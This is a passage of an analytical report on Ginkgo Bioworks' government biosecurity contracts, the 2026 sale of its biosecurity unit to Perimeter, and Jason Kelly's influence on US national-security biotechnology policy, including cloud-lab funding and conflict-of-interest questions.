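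In 2018 Ginkgo also put the combined ceiling of its biosecurity contracts at $64 million. That seems closer to its real income than $8.3 billion, but it probably includes a $43.5 million Department of Defense order to study biological threats, which Battelle held and Ginkgo only supported. The other contracts would then total about $20 million, some of which may have gone to partners.

### From Covid testing to airports

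Covid made biosecurity a much larger business for Ginkgo. NIH made its July 2020 testing award under a program to raise national testing capacity by finding existing laboratory systems. It used a letter contract, which lets a company start work before all the terms are agreed. NIH and Ginkgo settled the terms on 10 November without adding money, according to ProPublica's records.

NIH sensibly skipped competitive bidding in the first summer of the pandemic, since the normal process could have taken months. But this left it with no rival bids to compare the price against.

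Ginkgo also tested schoolchildren using pooled samples. In pooled testing, a laboratory combines swabs from a group, such as a class, and runs one test on the mixture. The people in the group need individual tests only if the result is positive. This saves a lot of money while infections are rare, but much less once most pools test positive.

Demand for mass testing was bound to fall as the pandemic eased. Biosurveillance, or collecting and analysing samples to find disease agents early, offered steadier work that called for many of the same skills. TipRanks' *Ginkgo Bioworks awarded CDC contract* reports that the CDC hired Ginkgo for its traveler-based genomic surveillance program. In genomic surveillance, the laboratory goes beyond an ordinary test by reading the genetic code of a virus in a sample, which can distinguish a new variant from one that is already common.

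Airports are a good place to look for variants because a few sites can cover travellers from many countries, including countries that sequence few samples themselves. But the program can detect a variant only if it samples an infected traveller, and an early warning is of little use unless health officials act on it.

The biosecurity unit also sold ENDAR. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Early Warning System for Biological Threats* presents it as a way to determine whether an organism is engineered, where the changes are and where any new genes came from. The page also suggests that ENDAR can help reveal malicious intent, but the published FELIX results do not support that. The evaluators tested whether the tools could detect engineering, and an attacker and a vaccine researcher could make the same genetic change.

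### Vaccine adjuvants and Ebola antibodies

Two other projects aim to protect or treat people after a threat appears. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency wants new adjuvants, the vaccine ingredients that strengthen the immune response. A good adjuvant can let a vaccine work with less of its main ingredient, which helps when supplies are short. It may also help people whose immune systems respond weakly.

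Ginkgo's partner is SaponiQx, an adjuvant specialist and a subsidiary of the drug company Agenus. The two companies plan to test large numbers of candidates in the laboratory and use machine learning to choose or design more, according to TipRanks' *Ginkgo Bioworks and Agenus subsidiary awarded MCDC vaccine contract*. One of their methods is generative molecular design, in which software proposes new molecules with the desired properties for the laboratory to make and test.

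Adjuvants are hard to develop because they must stimulate the immune system enough to help without causing serious side effects. Laboratory tests can narrow the list of candidates, but only trials in people can establish whether an adjuvant is safe and effective. The team's award is worth at most $6.2 million a year. No results appear to be public.

Consortium membership can take years to lead to work. Ginkgo had joined the Medical Countermeasures Defense Consortium by June 2018, more than five years before it announced this award.

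BARDA's $22.2 million project is closer to manufacturing. Antibodies can treat an infection by attaching to a virus and blocking it from entering cells. Outbreaks of Ebola virus and its relative Sudan virus are irregular, so the commercial market for treatments is small and unpredictable, and drug companies have little reason to invest without public money. A cheaper manufacturing process would let the government buy more doses with the same budget.

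This project relies on living cells, unlike DARPA's cell-free project. One partner, ProteoNic, is contributing vector and transposon technologies, according to Instrument Business Outlook. A vector is a piece of DNA that carries the antibody's gene into a cell, along with sequences that control how strongly the cell uses the gene. A transposon is a stretch of DNA that an enzyme can insert into the cell's genome. Once the antibody's gene is in the genome, the cell passes it on when it divides, so a manufacturer can grow a large population of cells that keeps producing the antibody. Ginkgo announced the project only in November 2025, and neither yields nor costs seem to be public yet.

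### The sale to Perimeter

Three months later Ginkgo decided to leave the biosecurity business. It signed an agreement with Perimeter Systems, a private company, on 26 February 2026 and completed the deal on 3 April. Perimeter took over substantially all of the unit's operations and gave Ginkgo a minority stake in return, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors.

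Perimeter also raised $60 million when the deal closed, which its law firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), describes as growth capital. This is not the price Perimeter paid Ginkgo. The investment firm Kanders & Company led the purchase and the funding round, joined by SCS Financial, Goldcrest Capital, Four Cities Capital and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told investors that the new backers focus on defense technology, according to Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

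When it announced the deal, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) called biosecurity "non-core" and said it would focus on autonomous laboratories. The unit was also losing money, though it was a small part of Ginkgo's financial trouble:

| | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity unit's net loss | $7.6 million | $6.5 million |
| Ginkgo's total net loss | $91.0 million | $82.6 million |
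| Cash used by the biosecurity unit's operations | $8.8 million | $0.3 million |
| Cash used by Ginkgo's other operations | $42.7 million | $46.4 million |

The biosecurity unit accounted for about 8% of Ginkgo's total loss in early 2026 and used hardly any cash that quarter, so selling it could do little to slow the company's spending. The better argument for the deal is that Perimeter has investors willing to fund biosecurity, while Ginkgo wanted to spend its own money on laboratories.

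Ginkgo's reported first-quarter revenue fell from $38.2 million to $19.5 million. The sale of the biosecurity business does not explain this drop, because the company excluded biosecurity from both figures.

Perimeter's prospects depend heavily on government budgets. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether biosecurity companies have a workable business model. Their usual customers are government agencies, and the White House's 2026 budget proposal would have cut BARDA's funding by $361 million (about 36%), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's by $150 million and the CDC's by about half. All three have hired Ginkgo. Congress can reject such cuts, but the threat of them still makes it risky to maintain laboratories and staff for an emergency that may not come soon.

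It is less clear which individual contracts Ginkgo transferred. Ginkgo says the unit serves governments that identify, monitor, prevent and mitigate biological threats. The airport program fits that description, and ENDAR was one of the unit's products, so both probably went to Perimeter. The adjuvant and antibody projects depend on Ginkgo's research laboratories, so they probably stayed with Ginkgo.

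It is less clear which company holds the umbrella contracts. Ginkgo Bioworks' *How to Partner* lists both JE-RDAP and the CDC testing contract as ways for agencies to hire the company, but the page is undated and may be older than the sale. An agency generally has to consent before another company can take over a federal contract, so some transfers may have taken longer than the sale.

Ginkgo and Perimeter also signed a transition services agreement, in which the seller usually continues to provide support, such as computer systems or accounting, until the buyer can manage alone. Ginkgo no longer runs the business, but as a minority shareholder it will still benefit if Perimeter does well.

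## Ginkgo's standing in national-security biotechnology policy

Ginkgo has had a say in US biotechnology policy through advisory roles, testimony to Congress and former staff in government. Its most important role began in December 2022, when leaders of the armed services committees in Congress chose Jason Kelly, its chief executive, to chair the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Government policy has since created demand for the laboratories that Ginkgo sells. That doesn't prove that Ginkgo caused the policy, or that its research contracts gave it the influence to do so.

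### Kelly's time as chair

Congress created the commission in the defense law for fiscal year 2022 to study how biotechnology would affect the Department of Defense and recommend how to respond. Congressional leaders of both parties picked its 12 members. Besides Kelly, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections* lists commissioners including four members of Congress, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and MIT engineer Angela Belcher. The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, had advised the president on biotechnology. The announcement is undated, but Inside Defense places it nine months after the first appointments, which were made in March 2022.

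Kelly led the commission through its interim report of December 2023 but left before the final one. Senator Todd Young replaced him as chair on 12 September 2024, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). Kelly said he would "return to focusing all of my attention on Ginkgo". The company needed his attention. It lost $439 million in the first nine months of 2024, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2025).

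The final report came out in April 2025, seven months after Kelly left. It recommended, in NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, that Congress authorise the National Science Foundation (NSF) to create a network of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely. Ginkgo had an obvious interest in this. The commission also wanted a single entry point to US biological data, standards to make the data usable for AI, and a program to sequence DNA from public lands. Those ideas could help Ginkgo because it sells biological data for training AI models, but they would also help many universities and rival companies.

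The commission also asked Congress to keep supporting two Pentagon programs that pay for pilot plants and factories, but those programs matter more to manufacturers than to Ginkgo, which works mostly in the laboratory.

It is unclear who on the commission proposed the cloud labs. Kelly had been making a similar case for years, but the commission also had other advice. According to a National Academies account of a workshop on AI and automation in biotechnology, the commission planned to draw on the discussions for its recommendations. In *The Future of Science* (2025), published 14 months after Kelly left, the commission again called for the United States to lead in automated, AI-powered research.

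### The conflict-of-interest question

Kelly remained Ginkgo's chief executive while he chaired the commission. Meghana (2023) reported in *Breaking News*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, that some ethics experts thought he had too many conflicts of interest. The worry was reasonable because a chair can influence which experts a commission hears and which ideas it takes seriously, and Ginkgo stood to gain from almost any increase in federal spending on biotechnology.

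John Pelissero, a government ethics scholar at Santa Clara University, was less concerned. He said in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ginkgo Chief Jason Kelly is Chairing a Federal Biotech Advisory Group* that most such commissions advise the executive branch, where officials can act on the advice at once. This one advises Congress, which might take years to act or never act. He also thought Congress probably wanted advice from people immersed in the industry.

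Pelissero was right about the value of expertise, but the commission influenced policy more directly than he expected. An agency that already has the necessary powers and money can adopt a recommendation before Congress passes a law. NSF adopted the cloud-lab recommendation within about 15 months, although Kelly had left the commission by then.

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute bars executive-branch officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own finances. The commission belongs to the legislative branch, so the statute did not cover Kelly's work there. It is unclear what disclosures the commission required of him, or whether he recused himself from any discussions.

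The National Academies, which advise the government on science, handled a similar case more openly. Patrick Boyle, a Ginkgo employee, sat on the committee that wrote their 2018 study *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Under the Academies' rules, a person with a conflict of interest may serve only if the conflict is unavoidable and the Academies promptly disclose it. They declared that Boyle's job gave him a conflict, kept him for his expertise and said so in the published study.

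### Testimony and workshops

In April 2021, before he became an adviser to Congress, Kelly testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security effects of trade with China. Kelly (2021) cited Ginkgo's Covid work as evidence that one general-purpose laboratory platform could respond to many kinds of threat, whereas many national resources are built for only one.

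Kelly made a more ambitious case to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 7 March 2024. *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly* (Kelly, 2024) calls Ginkgo's main laboratory, the Foundry, a potential "national asset" and compares its role to that of SpaceX in space or the chipmaker TSMC in electronics. Kelly argued that companies could rent the Foundry's capacity much as they rent computing power from Amazon, and that its experiments could supply the data that AI models of biology lack.

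Kelly was still chairing the commission, but he told the committee that he was speaking only as Ginkgo's chief executive. Later that month, Schneider and Ottinger (2024) interviewed him and Rozo for *Biotech 101* in their roles as the commission's chair and vice chair.

In his testimony, Kelly also used Ginkgo's government contracts to argue for the company's importance. He cited two IARPA projects, the ENDAR software and the cellular flight recorder, and said that Ginkgo's airport monitoring had found a Covid variant 42 days before it appeared in US clinics. He did not mention DARPA, even though Ginkgo had announced its protein contract with the agency only eight months earlier.

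He also warned against relying on China for basic research services and biosecurity tools. Many people in Washington share that view, but it also serves Ginkgo's commercial interests. By August 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks was advertising a drug-testing service as ten times cheaper than the one offered by WuXi, a Chinese competitor. Any restriction on Chinese laboratories would lead some of their American customers to look for a replacement.

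Reshma Shetty, another Ginkgo founder, had a smaller platform. On 1 July 2025 she gave one of the opening talks at a workshop on biomanufacturing for the Department of Defense. The National Academies' agenda, *Workshop Session on Transformative S&T for the Department of Defense* (2025), allots her 20 minutes to speak and ten for questions, the same as the speakers from Antheia and LanzaTech, two other biotechnology companies. The department's research office sponsored the workshop series, and its head of biotechnology, Kate Sixt, was on the next panel.

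The workshop's subjects included the commission's recommendations, so Shetty was speaking to people who might help carry them out. But it was a public event with several companies, and speaking there is weak evidence of influence over the department's later decisions.

### Renee Wegrzyn and Shyam Sankar

Renee Wegrzyn has worked for both Ginkgo and the agencies that fund it. According to the Milken Institute's *Renee Wegrzyn*, she spent more than a decade at DARPA, including five years as a program manager with a $250 million portfolio, and also advised IARPA. She joined Ginkgo in 2020, according to BioSpace's *White House Taps Ginkgo Bioworks Vet to Helm New Health Research Organization*. She was a vice president for business development there and worked on its Covid and infectious-disease business.

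Renee Wegrzyn was still at Ginkgo on 12 September 2022, when the White House announced that President Biden would make her the first director of ARPA-H, the health research agency, as Carstens reported in *Renee Wegrzyn Tapped to Head ARPA-H*. Biden appointed her on 11 October. ARPA-H made its wheat germ award to Ginkgo and its partners in April 2025.

The order of events is poor evidence of favouritism, though it looks suspicious. The Trump administration dismissed Wegrzyn in February 2025, two months before Ginkgo announced the award. The agency may have begun considering the project while she was there, but it is unclear whether she had any part in it. Biden's appointees also had to pledge to stay out of contracts involving a former employer for two years, a period that for her ended in October 2024. No recusal agreement of hers appears to be public, so outsiders cannot easily check how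 she handled Ginkgo's business.

Her earlier move raises a similar question. She was probably a program manager at DARPA in April 2018, when the agency gave Ginkgo and Transcriptic their joint contract. DARPA has many program managers, so her being there does not mean she chose the winners. Companies commonly and legally hire former officials for their knowledge of the agencies.

Shyam Sankar, who has chaired Ginkgo's board, is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts. In June 2025 the Army made him a reserve officer in a new unit of technology executives. He can presumably introduce Ginkgo's managers to people they would otherwise struggle to meet and help them understand military buyers. But a board chair mainly oversees management, and no public evidence seems to connect him to a particular Ginkgo award.

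### Cloud labs as government policy

The commission's cloud-lab idea soon gained support elsewhere. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in automated laboratories. In August, Young introduced a bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2676* (2025), to have NSF run a network of them. Ro Khanna, another member of the commission, is sponsoring the House version with Jay Obernolte, according to NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026). The network would connect NSF's laboratories with private ones, according to a CongressDocket summary. Ginkgo could therefore benefit as both a builder and an operator of laboratories.

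NSF started its own program that year without waiting for the bill. It offered up to $100 million for as many as six laboratories, and its announcement credited the White House's AI Action Plan but not the commission. By July 2026 the program had grown to $380 million for 20 teams over four years, with at least $20 million more from the Astera Institute, a science charity. This time NSF said the program implemented both the White House plan and the commission's recommendation. The commission had published the idea first, but the White House plan seems to have prompted NSF more directly.

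NSF also described the awards as part of the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. Ginkgo has described all these decisions in ways that make them sound closer to its own business:

| Policy | What the government decided | How Ginkgo described it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | To speed up AI-enabled science with automated laboratories | A call for cloud laboratories to keep the American bioeconomy competitive |
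| NSF network | To give 20 teams $380 million for work in fields from biology to metals and electronics | Part of "billions" that the White House and NSF are investing |
| Genesis Mission | To use AI across scientific discovery, with autonomous laboratories as one challenge | $5 billion of backing for a call to build autonomous laboratories |

Ginkgo's descriptions all have some basis, but an investor could easily overestimate the market from them. The NSF network covers much more than biology, and the Genesis Mission much more than laboratories. Even if the $5 billion figure is right, much of it may go to computers, software and research staff.

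Ginkgo has won some business from the policy. Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland have commissioned laboratories from it under the NSF program. The average award is $19 million, so three average awards would total $57 million. Ginkgo will receive only part of that, because the teams must also pay for staff, research and other equipment. Penn State, for example, is sharing the work on its $20 million award among 21 partners. The value of Ginkgo's three orders does not appear to be public.

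NSF funded the universities' teams, and the universities chose Ginkgo. Any influence Ginkgo had on the policy would therefore have helped create the market, but the company still had to persuade each customer. Most of the 20 teams are not on Ginkgo's list.

### The Pentagon's factory money

The Department of Defense has put far more money into biological manufacturing than it has offered Ginkgo for research. In its February 2026 report *Defense Industrial Base*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counts $965.2 million across three programs from fiscal year 2020 to 2025. Ginkgo's separate DARPA protein contract has a ceiling equal to about 2% of that.

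| Program | Funding | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| BioMADE | $557.2 million | A partnership with over 300 members, for research projects and pilot plants |
| Tri-Service Biotechnology for a Resilient Supply Chain | $281.9 million | Mainly military laboratories, for research and equipment |
| Distributed Bioindustrial Manufacturing Program | $126.1 million | Companies planning commercial-scale factories |

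GAO does not mention Ginkgo. The company could still be involved, because GAO does not name the 34 companies that shared more than $59 million for factory plans, and BioMADE generally keeps its joint projects with the department private. But the factory program is unlikely to bring Ginkgo much money, because the company does not make products in bulk.

The results so far are modest. The Army has converted an old chemical defense building into a pilot plant, and by July 2025 officials had chosen about 15 of the more than 30 military laboratory projects to move towards regular use. They had delayed tests of many others while waiting for their full 2025 funding. BioMADE has chosen sites for three pilot plants, in Minnesota, California and Iowa. The factory program planned to sign its first construction agreement, worth up to $100 million, in 2026, and any factory will take years to open.

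The department was also due to give Congress a plan for its biotechnology work by the end of 2025. It postponed delivery to September 2026, citing rapid changes in the field and a government shutdown.

This spending suggests that Ginkgo's influence on defense policy has limits. Department officials think the main obstacle is a shortage of manufacturing plants that can turn laboratory successes into products. Kelly's testimony concentrated on an earlier step, designing and testing organisms in the laboratory. If Ginkgo had been steering the department's priorities, more of the money would probably have gone to that step.

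### Explanations for Ginkgo's influence

Research contracts may have helped Ginkgo gain a voice in policy, but private money probably helped more. By April 2021, investors valued the company at $4.5 billion, and it had recently raised over $930 million, according to USCC's *Jason Kelly, Ph.D* (2021). The amount raised was nearly a hundred times the $9.5 million DARPA award that Ginkgo shared with Transcriptic. A committee looking for someone to explain the industry would easily have found Kelly even if Ginkgo had never worked for DARPA.

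Publicity also helped Ginkgo's standing. CNBC had put the company on its list of fast-growing companies three years running, and Kelly could describe its work simply, as programming cells like computers. But size and fame don't fully explain Ginkgo's standing, because the company was much smaller by July 2025, when the National Academies still gave Shetty an opening talk. The founders' long experience in the field may have mattered more by then than the company's share price.

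The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending and the subjects they raise, but these reports give little evidence of whether they changed anyone's mind. Some of the persuasion was informal. Kelly thanked the House committee for visiting Ginkgo a few weeks before he testified, and a tour of its large robotic laboratory would probably be more memorable than his seven pages of written testimony.

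Concern about falling behind China may best explain why Congress wanted to hear from a company like Ginkgo. Both bodies that took Kelly's testimony exist because of competition with China, and Pentagon officials gave GAO the same reason for investing in biological manufacturing. Congress would probably have sought out an American biotechnology executive even if Ginkgo had held no contracts.

There is some evidence that the contracts improved Ginkgo's standing. Kelly used the IARPA projects to support his case in Congress. When he left the commission, the leaders of the armed services committees called companies like Ginkgo "integral" to the government's work on biotechnology and national security, though praise for a departing member is weak evidence on its own. The contracts probably made Kelly more credible on security. Without them, Ginkgo might have struggled to get a hearing on the subject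 because it made products such as perfume ingredients.

The government may also have influenced Ginkgo. In November 2025, a few months after the AI Action Plan, Ginkgo cited the plan when promoting its AI-enabled laboratories and was preparing to run 46 major instruments in Boston. It then sold its biosecurity business and expanded the Boston laboratory. Ginkgo had worked on automation for years, but federal money gave it another reason to make laboratories its main business.
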